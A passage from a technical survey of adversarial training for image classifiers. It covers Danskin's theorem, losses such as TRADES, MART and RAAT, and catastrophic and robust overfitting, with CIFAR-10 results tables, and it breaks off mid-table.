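The perturbation adds a term to the update that moves each weight towards zero, alongside the usual term that fits the image. In the earlier example with 3,072 weights of ±0.01, the attacked score m was −0.46, so the factor 1/(1 + e^m) in the formula is 0.61. The added term therefore moves each weight towards zero by 0.61 × 8/255, or 0.019, times the learning rate.

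### Danskin's theorem

For other models the usual justification is a theorem from John Danskin's 1967 book on max-min problems in weapons allocation. Write g(θ, δ) for the loss L(θ, x + δ, y) on one image and φ(θ) for its maximum over the perturbation set S. Suppose that S is closed and bounded, that g is differentiable in θ for every δ, and that this gradient varies continuously with both θ and δ. Then φ has a slope in every direction d, namely

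$$\phi'(\theta; d)=\max_{\delta\in S^*(\theta)} d\cdot\nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,\delta),$$

where S*(θ) is the set of all perturbations that reach the maximum. If there is only one such perturbation δ*, then φ is differentiable and

$$\nabla\phi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,\delta^*).$$

A small change in the weights moves the worst-case perturbation δ*. But δ* is already at a maximum, so to first order no allowed movement can raise the loss, and the gradient doesn't need a term for the movement. Mądry and colleagues used this result, Danskin's theorem, in 2017 to argue that training on PGD perturbations solves the min-max problem. They acknowledged that the theorem's assumptions do not hold exactly for their networks.

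The theorem requires a global maximum, but PGD finds at best a local one. Mądry and colleagues answer that a local maximum is the global maximum over some smaller set S′ around it, so the theorem applies to an adversary confined to S′. The update then reduces the loss against that adversary, though the loss may still rise elsewhere in S. Maini and colleagues accept that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to approximate maxima, and justify the method by the robustness it achieves in practice.

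Liang and colleagues show how a bad inner solution can stop training altogether. Their model has one weight θ and one data point at zero, and the problem is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{-1\le x'\le 1}\ \max(\theta x',\,0)^2 .$$

At θ = 1 the worst input is x′ = 1, where the loss is 1 and its gradient with respect to θ is 2, so a gradient descent step reduces θ. At x′ = 0 the gradients with respect to the input and θ are both zero, so a gradient search for the worst input can stop there, and θ then doesn't change. The loss is also flat for every negative x′, so a PGD search that starts at a random point between −1 and 1 would get stuck half the time.

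Another difficulty is the creases in the output of ReLU networks, where the loss is not smooth. Mądry and colleagues reply that the creases take up no volume, so training will practically never land on one. Liang and colleagues give a version of the theorem that allows creases, but only if the loss is "Clarke regular" in the weights. Roughly, this permits creases that point down, like the one in |t|, and excludes those that point up, like the one in −|t|. A ReLU network can contain both kinds, since a later layer may multiply a unit's output by a negative weight. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* uses a version that needs the loss to be convex in the weights, which is not true of deep networks either. (*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) is a work on the theory of robust training.)

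### When several perturbations tie

The theorem gives a gradient only if the worst perturbation is unique. Mądry and colleagues nevertheless stated a corollary for ties: take any one of the worst perturbations, and a step against its weight gradient lowers the worst-case loss, provided that gradient isn't zero. The corollary is false, as a small example shows. Let the worst-case loss for two weights t₁ and t₂ be

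$$h(t_1,t_2)=t_1+2|t_2|=\max_{-1\le\delta\le1}\,(t_1+2\delta t_2).$$

At t₂ = 0 every δ gives the same loss. Suppose that the search returns δ = 1, where the weight gradient is (1, 2). A step of size η against it leads from (t₁, 0) to (t₁ − η, −2η), and the worst-case loss becomes

$$t_1-\eta+2\cdot 2\eta=t_1+3\eta .$$

The loss has risen, and it would rise for any positive η. Yet a descent direction exists, because reducing t₁ alone lowers the loss by exactly the size of the step.

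In their proof, Mądry and colleagues showed that φ rises in the direction of the gradient and wrongly concluded that it falls in the opposite direction. That is true of a smooth function, but at a crease a function can rise in both directions. For the direction −(1, 2), Danskin's formula gives a directional derivative equal to the maximum of −(1 + 4δ), which is 3, at δ = −1, so φ rises that way too. As soon as the step lowers the loss at δ = 1, the perturbation δ = −1 becomes the worst one.

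Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, pointed out the error and gave their own counterexample. They also proposed a remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which combines the weight gradients of several adversarial examples, using non-negative coefficients that sum to 1, to get the steepest descent of the worst-case loss. In the example above, the perturbations δ = 1 and δ = −1 have the gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2). Their average is (1, 0), and a step in the opposite direction lowers h. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes how to adapt DDi to language models.

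Whether this matters in practice depends partly on how common ties are. PGD runs from different starting points reach distant perturbations with similar losses. Volkan Cevher, a co-author of the DDi paper, takes this as evidence that the worst perturbation is typically not unique (Cevher, in *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, the slides of a talk). The losses are only similar, though, and exact ties may be rare. But near ties can cause the same problem when the steps are large. With t₂ = 0.01 in the example, the worst perturbation is unique and a small enough step against (1, 2) lowers h, but any step above about 0.013 overshoots the crease and raises h.

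On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues tested DDi in networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation (a common component that rescales a layer's signals using statistics of the current batch). DDi raised robustness faster than PGD training early on and was more stable. In networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, ordinary PGD training still did better. They say that current theory can't explain this.

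Theorists often assume that ties between worst perturbations do not occur. *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (2025) assumes a unique worst perturbation for every model and example, because otherwise the worst-case loss may not be smooth and the paper's analysis would fail. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, studies models simple enough for the inner maximum to have an exact solution. Their output depends on a single weighted sum of the inputs, the data come from one or two Gaussian clusters, and training uses each example once. Sabelli derives equations for large numbers of inputs that predict the course of training until the conditions of Danskin's theorem first fail.

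The outer step can be difficult even for least-squares regression with noiseless data from one cluster. Sabelli proves that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the weights with the lowest worst-case loss in this setting, although a suitable constant rate does without an adversary. The reason seems to be that the adversary keeps the gradients from vanishing at the best weights. For small budgets, these are the true weights w, which predict every clean example perfectly. Without an adversary, every example's gradient is zero at w, so training settles. An adversary with an ℓ2 budget of ε can still shift each prediction up or down by ε‖w‖₂, and both shifts give the same squared error. Each example therefore has two tied worst perturbations, both with nonzero gradients, so steps of constant size keep moving the weights.

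Deep networks seem to have a related problem. Dabouei, Taherkhani and colleagues, in *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training*, measured larger and more variable weight gradients in adversarial training than in ordinary training. The higher variance slows the convergence of the usual optimiser, gradient descent with momentum. Their alternative limits how much each example contributes to the batch's average gradient.

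### The founding results

Mądry and colleagues trusted the loop for the simpler reason that the loss on perturbed training images fell steadily in their experiments. They compared two residual networks on CIFAR-10, using the PGD settings described earlier. One network's layers were up to ten times as wide as the other's.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
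| Narrow | Ordinary | 92.7% | 0.8% |
| Wide | Ordinary | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Narrow | PGD | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% |

The MNIST network classified 98.8% of clean images correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack. With ordinary training, the same architecture classified 99.2% of clean images correctly but only 6.4% under FGSM. The adversarially trained networks were the first to resist such a broad range of attacks. Mądry and colleagues called their CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory", and the figures are now of historical interest.

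Extra width helped clean accuracy more than robust accuracy. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 13.3 points in the narrow network and 7.9 points in the wide one, while the extra width raised robust accuracy by only 2.1 points.

In a separate experiment on MNIST, Mądry and colleagues tested how network size affects training. Their smallest network had two convolutional layers, with two and four filters (small patterns of weights that the network slides across the image), followed by a layer of 64 units. They then kept doubling its size. Even small networks learned to classify digits with ordinary training, but after training against PGD, they predicted one fixed class for every image.

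This outcome makes sense under the min-max objective. A network that gives each of the ten digits a probability of one tenth for every image has a loss of ln 10, about 2.3, whatever the adversary does. An accurate but fragile network can have a much higher worst-case loss. If a network is too small to be both accurate and robust, giving every image the same prediction may produce the lowest worst-case loss it can reach. The adversarial loss fell as Mądry and colleagues made the networks larger. They attributed this to robust classification needing a more complicated decision boundary.

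Mądry and colleagues also examined the full-sized robust MNIST network. Its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, and each of those had a single non-zero weight, so the layer produced three copies of the image, each with every pixel below some threshold set to zero. With a threshold above 0.3, for example, a blank pixel stays at zero whatever the adversary does to it. They tried building such features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, but PGD fooled those networks on every test image.

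### Two terms instead of one: TRADES

Plain adversarial training puts only perturbed images into the loss, so its only setting for trading clean accuracy against robustness is the perturbation budget. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the TRADES loss, which adds another.

They began by splitting the robust error, the share of images that the classifier gets wrong under some allowed perturbation. An image can count towards it in two ways. Either the classifier is wrong on the clean image already (a natural error), or it is right on the clean image and some allowed perturbation changes the prediction (a boundary error). No image can do both, so

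$$\text{robust error}=\text{natural error}+\text{boundary error}.$$

Wang and Liu (2025) note in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* that boundary errors occur only at images sufficiently close to the decision boundary.

Gradient descent can't minimise either error directly, because an error is a yes-or-no outcome with no useful gradient. Cross-entropy on the clean image is the usual substitute for natural error. For boundary error, suppose that there are two classes and that the sign of a score f decides between them. A perturbation changes the prediction only if f(x) and f(x + δ) have opposite signs. This condition doesn't mention the correct label, so the substitute can compare the attacked output with the clean output. With several classes, TRADES makes this comparison with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from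 another:

$$L_{\text{TRADES}}=-\ln p_y(x)+\beta\max_{\delta\in S}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

Here p(x) is the set of class probabilities for the clean image, p_y(x) is the probability of the correct class, and β is the weight of the penalty. The inner search now maximises the divergence. It has to start away from the clean image because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at δ = 0.

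Take an image for which a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 when clean and 0.6 under attack. The clean term is −ln 0.9 = 0.105. The divergence is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.6}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.4}=0.365-0.139=0.226,$$

and with a weight of 5 the total loss is 0.105 + 5 × 0.226 = 1.24.

Suppose a second network gives 0.7 on the clean image and the same 0.6 under attack. Its clean term is higher, at 0.357, but its divergence is only 0.022, so its total is 0.46. Under plain adversarial training, both networks have the same loss, −ln 0.6 = 0.51. Under TRADES with a weight of 5, the second has a much lower loss, but below a weight of about 1.2 the first has the lower loss. A large weight therefore favours predictions that change less under attack, even if they are less confident on clean images. With a weight of zero the loss is the ordinary one, and with a very large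 weight the best solution approaches a constant output, as in the smallest MNIST networks.

On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues reported that raising the weight from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 88.6% to 84.9% and raised accuracy under twenty-step PGD from 49.1% to 56.6%.

The penalty only approximates boundary error. In the worked example, it is large even though the prediction stays correct. A shift in predicted probabilities from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51) changes the prediction, but the divergence is only 0.0008.

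### Treating some images differently: MART and helper examples

MART, a loss from 2020, goes back to training on the perturbed image and adds a TRADES-style penalty aimed at images that the network misclassifies. It multiplies the penalty by one minus the probability that the network gives to the correct class on the clean image. In the worked example, that probability is 0.9, which leaves 10% of the penalty. For an image with a probability of 0.2, 80% remains.

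*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compares these losses with its own method, RAAT, on CIFAR-10 under the same training conditions. The results are averages over three runs for an 18-layer residual network and a much wider 28-layer one. AutoAttack is the stronger of the two tests shown.

| Loss | Small: clean | Small: 100-step PGD | Small: AutoAttack | Large: clean | Large: 100-step PGD | Large: AutoAttack |
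|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 82.9% | 50.3% | 46.7% | 87.5% | 54.4% | 51.0% |
| TRADES | 79.7% | 51.9% | 47.6% | 85.4% | 56.2% | 51.9% |
| MART | 77.9% | 52.8% | 46.7% | 82.8% | 57.5% | 50.9% |
| RAAT | 83.7% | 53.5% | 47.9% | 87.5% | 57.6% | 51.8% |

TRADES raises robust accuracy by about 0.9 points over plain adversarial training on both networks, but lowers clean accuracy by two to three points. MART gains 2.5 and 3.1 points under PGD, but these gains disappear under AutoAttack, and its clean accuracy is about five points lower. Under AutoAttack, the four loss functions differ by at most 1.2 points on either network, while moving from the small network to the large one adds about four points for each.

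Helper-based adversarial training (HAT), from 2022, is based on the idea that adversarial training pushes the decision boundary further from some images than it needs to. It adds a third copy of each image, the helper, to the TRADES loss, with a perturbation twice as large as the normal one. The helper's label is the class that an ordinarily trained network assigns to the normally perturbed image. This is often not the original class, so the network is free to change its prediction beyond the perturbation budget.

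On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, Wang and colleagues list HAT at 59.2% clean accuracy and 23.8% accuracy under AutoAttack with the 18-layer network. Plain adversarial training has lower clean accuracy, at 56.6%, but higher accuracy under AutoAttack, at 25.0%. The comparison is loose because the HAT figures come from earlier publications whose training recipes may differ.

### Giving the adversary its own objective

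Every method so far searches for perturbations that increase a smooth substitute for classification error. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) trace several failures of adversarial training to this choice. The standard form is a zero-sum game in which the defender lowers cross-entropy and the adversary raises it.

Cross-entropy suits the defender, since a low worst-case loss guarantees few errors. It suits the adversary less well, since a high loss need not mean that an error has occurred. Suppose that there are three classes and the search has to choose between two perturbations:

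| Perturbation | Correct class | Second class | Third class | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.92 | Correct |
| B | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.80 | Wrong |

A search that maximises cross-entropy picks A, which the classifier still labels correctly. Training on A leaves the misclassification at B out of the loss.

In their method BETA ("best targeted attack"), Robey and colleagues therefore have the adversary maximise the margin loss described earlier, searching separately for each wrong class. If any allowed perturbation causes an error, this search, if exact, will find one. The defender still minimises cross-entropy, but on inputs with the perturbation chosen this way.

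The theoretical guarantee again depends on solving the inner problem exactly, but PGD can only approximate the solution. BETA also requires nine separate searches per image on CIFAR-10. Its clearest reported benefit is stability. In learning curves that Cevher presents, robust test accuracy under twenty-step PGD declines late in training with the standard method but not with BETA.

### Letting the scores change with the perturbation

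TRADES penalises any change in the output under attack. Two recent methods are instead based on the idea that the output should change with the image, as long as the predicted class stays the same.

Wang and Liu attacked an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 with twenty-step PGD and measured how much the class scores moved. The scores moved less on images where the attack succeeded than on those where it failed. In an ordinarily trained network tested with random noise, the reverse was true. They conclude that adversarial training makes the network learn the hard images too well and ignore perturbations that could have helped to place the boundary.

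Other explanations would fit the same measurement. An image whose two highest scores are nearly equal needs only a small change to flip the network's prediction, so we should expect small changes among the successful attacks. The group also includes images that the network got wrong before any attack.

The RPAT method adds a penalty to the usual loss on the perturbed image. The penalty applies when the network's scores at the midpoint between the clean and perturbed images are not halfway between its scores on those two images. For instance, if the correct class scores 4 on the clean image and 1 on the perturbed one, it should score 2.5 at the midpoint.

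With the 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, RPAT raised the clean accuracy of plain adversarial training from 82.9% to 83.2% and its AutoAttack accuracy from 46.7% to 48.0%. The gains were less consistent elsewhere. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose by 1.7 points but AutoAttack accuracy fell by 0.1. Adding the penalty to MART on CIFAR-10 lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points and raised robust accuracy by 0.3. Wang and Liu also combined it with ReBAT, a strong method that averages the weights during training. On a wide 34-layer network, this raised clean accuracy from 85.3% to 86.8% and AutoAttack accuracy by 0.2 points to 55.0%.

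Wang and colleagues based their 2026 method, RAAT, on an experiment with images close to the decision boundary. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with plain adversarial training, then picked out the correctly classified images that an attack could get misclassified with a tenth of the usual budget. In new training runs, they reduced the perturbations on these images to a tenth of the budget, or to zero. Robust accuracy hardly changed, and the small perturbations improved clean accuracy. Weakening the perturbations on the other images badly damaged robustness.

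Earlier methods differ in how they treat such images. GAIRAT, from 2021, gives them extra weight, while MMA, from 2020, adapts the size of the perturbation to each image. Neither does well under AutoAttack. In figures Wang and colleagues collected for another 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, GAIRAT reaches 37.7% and MMA 37.2%, compared with 49.9% for plain adversarial training with weight averaging. MMA's clean accuracy is high, however, at 85.5%.

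RAAT uses a small fixed perturbation for images near the boundary and adds a consistency penalty. It makes two randomly cropped or flipped versions of each image, perturbs both and blends the results. The penalty applies when the network's prediction for the blend differs from the same blend of its predictions for the two unperturbed versions.

Compared with plain adversarial training, RAAT gained 0.8 points of clean accuracy and 1.2 points under AutoAttack on the small network. On the large network it gained 0.8 points under AutoAttack and almost nothing in clean accuracy. Much of this may come from using two versions of each image, which an earlier method, Consistency-AT, also does. In the same tests, Consistency-AT reached 83.4% clean accuracy and 47.7% under AutoAttack on the small network. RAAT beat it there by 0.3 and 0.2 points, about the size of the variation between runs, and on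 the large network by 0.6 and 0.9 points.

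## Two ways that training fails

During adversarial training, a model can lose much of the robustness it has gained while the training loss looks normal. In catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under multi-step attacks falls to nearly zero within about one epoch (one pass through the training data). This mostly happens when the adversarial examples used for training are made with a single gradient step. Robust overfitting is slower and also affects PGD training. Accuracy under attack declines on new images over many epochs while it keeps rising on the training images.

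### Why people train with one step

By the earlier count, FGSM training takes less than a quarter of the compute of training with ten PGD steps. Until 2020 most researchers thought FGSM training was useless, because PGD broke the networks it produced. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found that it can work if the attack starts from a random point in the perturbation set. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and tested them with 50 steps of PGD and ten restarts.

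| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |

All five runs used a training recipe with half-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls. This recipe accounts for much of their speed. Mądry and colleagues had needed more than 80 hours for PGD training, though with a different network.

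The two runs that ended at 0.0% had high clean accuracy, and their training appeared normal. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting and suggested that it explained why earlier attempts at FGSM training had failed.

### What the collapse looks like

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) gives the most detailed record of this failure. Pan trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM. Within one epoch, accuracy on held-out images under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5%, though the network still resisted the FGSM attack used in training. The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 in all three runs.

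Pan also saved the weights every 100 batches, about a quarter of an epoch. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the directions of the training attack and a PGD perturbation fell from 0.82 to 0.00. Saves every 25 batches showed that the steepest part of the fall took 75 batches.

Images lost robustness at different times. About 16% of those that were robust at the start became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image. The correct class tended to have only a small lead over the next one on these images. In a second, independent training run, images became vulnerable in a similar order.

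Someone who logs only the training loss and clean accuracy will miss these failures. The basic check is accuracy under ten-step PGD on about 1,000 held-out images, measured every epoch. Weaker attacks give misleading results, since accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% as the collapse progressed. The gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy isn't a reliable warning either, because Pan found gaps of 15 points in healthy runs.

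Detecting the failure earlier requires measurements within the epoch. In Pan's runs, the cosine between the training attack and PGD fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robustness dropped. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) propose a signal that takes less computation, the cosine between the input gradient at the attack's starting point and the gradient at the perturbed image. Training already computes the first gradient for the attack, and the second takes almost no extra computation during the weight update. In their FGSM run, this cosine began to drop about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated.

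Held-out PGD accuracy can also fail to reveal a collapse. In one of Pan's runs, which used a different single-step method, held-out PGD accuracy stayed at 59%, but accuracy on the test images was 25.6% under 50-step PGD and below 8% under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy was 92.6%, about what an ordinarily trained network reaches, which is itself suspicious. Testing a finished network therefore requires a longer attack than the one used to monitor training.

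### Explanation one: the loss stops being locally linear

FGSM finds the exact worst-case perturbation if the input gradient is the same everywhere in the ball of allowed perturbations around an image. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, measured how nearly this holds with gradient alignment, the cosine similarity between the gradient at the image and the gradient at a random point in the ball. It is 1 if the loss is linear in the ball and near 0 if the two gradients are unrelated.

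In their CIFAR-10 run, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 in the epoch of the collapse. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, and accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so FGSM had been nearly as good an attack as PGD while needing less computation.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then reproduced the collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had turned into a Laplace filter, an edge detector that strongly amplifies pixel noise. When they set it to zero, alignment recovered from 0.08 to 0.71. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) also reports such a filter after FGSM training, but none after training with a penalty that keeps gradients aligned. In deep networks, however, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not trace the collapse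 to particular filters.

Teymourian and colleagues attacked a collapsed CIFAR-10 network with FGSM steps of different sizes. The network classified 91.3% of images correctly after a step of 5/255 but only 38.2% after a step of 3/255, and PGD with a budget of 3/255 reduced its accuracy to 0.2%. The loss must therefore rise and then fall along the path of the attack. As in the two-pixel example, the full FGSM step seems to overshoot a peak. The weight updates lower the loss where the step lands but leave the peak unchanged.

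This account has the most support. Direct measurements from several groups back it, and penalising misaligned gradients usually prevents the collapse. It explains how FGSM fails but is less informative about why training moves towards weights that make it fail.

### Explanation two: the network reads the label off the attack

FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation carries some information about that label. A network might learn to recognise the perturbation and ignore the object in the image. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a small pattern, the trigger, in training images so that the network learns to respond to it. After the collapse, the paper's networks classified FGSM-perturbed training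 images at least about as well as clean ones, although the perturbation is meant to make classification harder.

To test the idea, they kept a running average of the perturbation signs for each class and penalised the network when its perturbations came close to the average for their class. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16/255, random-start FGSM training ended at 0.0% accuracy under ten-step PGD without the penalty and 34.0% with it. Collapsed networks also had some weights far from the average size in their layer, and penalising these outliers prevented the collapse too. One epoch of ordinary training on clean images restored a collapsed network, but the collapse tended to return when adversarial training resumed.

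One measurement by Zhao and colleagues fits the idea less well. Perturbations of different classes were clearly separated in a healthy network but overlapped almost completely in a collapsed one. If they carried a strong marker for each class, they should be distinct after the collapse. The researchers argue that the trigger is only a small part of the perturbation. The penalty experiment isn't decisive either, because a penalty that changes the perturbations also changes the input gradients, and could work by keeping the loss more linear.

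### Explanation three: the weights drift

Pan looked at the weights instead of the inputs. Alongside the current weights w, Pan kept a moving average w̄, updated after every batch by

$$\bar w \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar w + 0.0005\,w .$$

This is roughly an average over the last 2,000 batches, or five epochs. The network with averaged weights stayed 44–46% accurate under PGD throughout the collapse. Pan then tested points on the straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the training attack at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but after the collapse robust accuracy fell by about three quarters along the line. On this account, the weights drift in directions that hardly affect the training loss, so training does not correct the drift.

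The path may be less flat than this suggests. The runs used label smoothing, which replaces the target probability of 1 for the correct class with a lower value. With the usual form of smoothing at Pan's setting, the loss can't go below about 1.4, while a uniform guess among ten classes has a loss of 2.3. If Pan's measured loss includes the smoothing, 7.5% of it is about a sixth of the range between those two values. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, FGSM accuracy doubled during the collapse, so their training loss almost certainly fell.

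Pan also concedes that in plain FGSM training the drift has a persistent direction and eventually moves the average too, which looks more like a push than a random walk. The drift account is therefore better at explaining why training doesn't recover than why the collapse starts. It is compatible with the other two accounts, since a network could drift towards weights that make the loss more curved and also make the perturbations recognisable.

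### Random starts work by shortening the step

Wong and colleagues thought random starts helped by making the training perturbations more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on PGD perturbations moved to the corners of the ℓ∞ ball, where every pixel value changes by the full budget. Accuracy under attack was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so perturbations from the interior of the ball gave no benefit.

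They found that the random start helps because it shortens the perturbation. Some pixel values begin on the far side of the ball and don't reach the edge in one step. With a step of 10/255 and a budget of 8/255, the resulting perturbation has about the same Euclidean length as an FGSM step of 7/255, and the linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. An FGSM step of 7/255 with no randomness gave 45.4% robust accuracy, against 45.6% with the random start and 36.4% with a full FGSM step. All three runs stopped early, before any collapse. Length also explains why the run with a step of 16/255 in the first table failed. A step of twice the budget carries every pixel value to the edge wherever it started, so the perturbation has its full length again.

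Random starts add almost no computation, but training still fails at larger budgets. On CIFAR-10, they raised the largest budget at which FGSM training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 the network again ended with no robustness. N-FGSM, a variant from 2022, draws the starting noise from a range twice as wide as the budget and doesn't clip the result, and it works at larger budgets.

### Reusing gradients and aligning them

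Shafahi and colleagues proposed "free" adversarial training in 2019. Their method uses the gradients from each backward pass to update both the weights and the image. It repeats every batch, typically eight times, so that the perturbation can build up. It also cuts the number of epochs by the same factor, which keeps the total compute close to that of ordinary training. The perturbation carries over from one batch to the next, although it was made for different images.

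Wong and colleagues applied their fast recipe to free training and measured 78.4% clean accuracy and 46.2% accuracy under PGD, in 21 minutes. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports 85.9% clean and 46.1% robust accuracy on a wide 34-layer network. Free training can also collapse, though at larger perturbation budgets than plain FGSM. PGD training with only two steps can collapse too.

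Andriushchenko and Flammarion's method, GradAlign, instead targets the cause they identified. It trains on FGSM examples and adds a penalty proportional to one minus the gradient alignment. GradAlign prevented the collapse in their CIFAR-10 runs even at 32/255, but training with it collapsed in all three runs by Zhao and colleagues at 16/255. Differences in the training settings may explain the disagreement. Because the penalty depends on gradients, minimizing it requires differentiating a gradient, and training takes about three times as long as with FGSM.

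Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty methods by training the same 18-layer network for 100 epochs with each. They kept the weights from the epoch with the best held-out accuracy under PGD, so the figures for methods that collapse come from before the collapse. These are their CIFAR-10 results for some of the methods, with a budget of 8/255.

| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Minutes |
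|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 33 |
| FGSM from a random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 32 |
| Free training | 75.2% | 44.3% | 33 |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.8% | 32 |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0% | 94 |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% | 43 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 |

The random-start result had a standard deviation of more than five points across runs. GradAlign is hard to justify here, since N-FGSM does about as well in a third of the training time. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 64-by-64 photographs in 200 classes, GradAlign took longer than PGD training. LIET, a method from 2025, removes label information from the single-step procedure, as the trigger explanation would suggest. It comes within half a point of PGD in little more than a third of the training time.

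### SORA: choosing the step from the curvature

A fixed step can overshoot the peak of the loss, and SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, estimates where the peak is. Let g be the input gradient and p = sign(g) the direction of the FGSM step. To second order, a step of size t raises the loss by

$$t\,\|g\|_1+\tfrac12 t^2\,p^{\top}Hp,$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. If the curvature term is negative, the peak is at t* = −‖g‖₁/(pᵀHp). Computing H would be far too slow. But after a trial step of size α the gradient is g′ ≈ g + αHp, and substituting this gives

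$$t^*=\frac{\alpha}{1-p\cdot g'/\|g\|_1}.$$

In the two-pixel example, the first pixel contributes d − d²/8 to the loss, so its gradient is 1 at the start and −1 after a full step of 8. The formula gives 8/(1 + 1) = 4, which is where that contribution peaks.

The method takes g′ from the backward pass that updates the weights, so it needs no extra pass. It applies the estimate to the next batch and smooths the ratio over time. It also replaces α with a constant of 0.02 and limits the step to twice the budget. Each pixel value then moves by a random amount between zero and that step. With a budget of 8/255, the step shrinks only when the smoothed ratio falls below about 0.68.

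On CIFAR-10 this almost never happened, and SORA was no more robust than N-FGSM. Accuracy under ten-step PGD was 48.6% with SORA and 48.7% with N-FGSM, while clean accuracy was 79.9% and 79.1%. SORA did better than N-FGSM on other datasets. On PathMNIST, a set of microscope images of colorectal tissue, accuracy under AutoAttack was 35.5% with SORA and 1.9% with N-FGSM. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it was 18.6% with SORA and 15.5% with N-FGSM.

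The PathMNIST comparison overstates SORA's lead over N-FGSM, because Teymourian and colleagues chose two of SORA's settings on that dataset but ran N-FGSM with its standard settings. With half the usual step size, N-FGSM reached 37.1% accuracy under PGD on PathMNIST, compared with 45.6% for SORA. But the same change lowered N-FGSM's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.7% to 39.8%. SORA's real advantage is that the same settings worked on both datasets, so nobody had to use the time it saved to search for new ones.

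### Going back to healthy weights

Another approach is to reverse a collapse after it begins. Pan resets the weights to their moving average whenever held-out accuracy under PGD falls more than eight points below its best value. This threshold lies between the largest drop in a healthy run, 6.5 points, and the smallest drop at the start of a collapse, 9.6 points. Pan applied the rule to a single-step method that also penalises differences between the clean and perturbed outputs. Without resets, two of four runs collapsed to about 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. With resets, all four ended at 50.2% or higher, and training took about half as long as PGD training.

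Four successes are weak evidence because, by Pan's calculation, they are compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%. The rule also did not fix plain FGSM training, where it reached only 38.3%, about the same as keeping the best averaged weights.

Stopping before the collapse is simpler, but it leaves the network undertrained. When Wong and colleagues stopped plain FGSM training early, the network had 38.9% robust accuracy and only 71.1% clean accuracy.

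### Robust overfitting

Training with more PGD steps avoids the collapse at the usual budgets, but robust accuracy on new images still declines gradually later in training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, 2020) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured robust accuracy on the test images throughout. It peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100. By the end of training it had fallen to 48.6%, even though the loss on the perturbed training images had kept falling. In ordinary training, accuracy on new images usually keeps improving or levels off, so people tend to train for as long as they can.

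Rice and colleagues found the same decline on other datasets and in both common norms.

| Data | Budget | Best robust accuracy | At the end |
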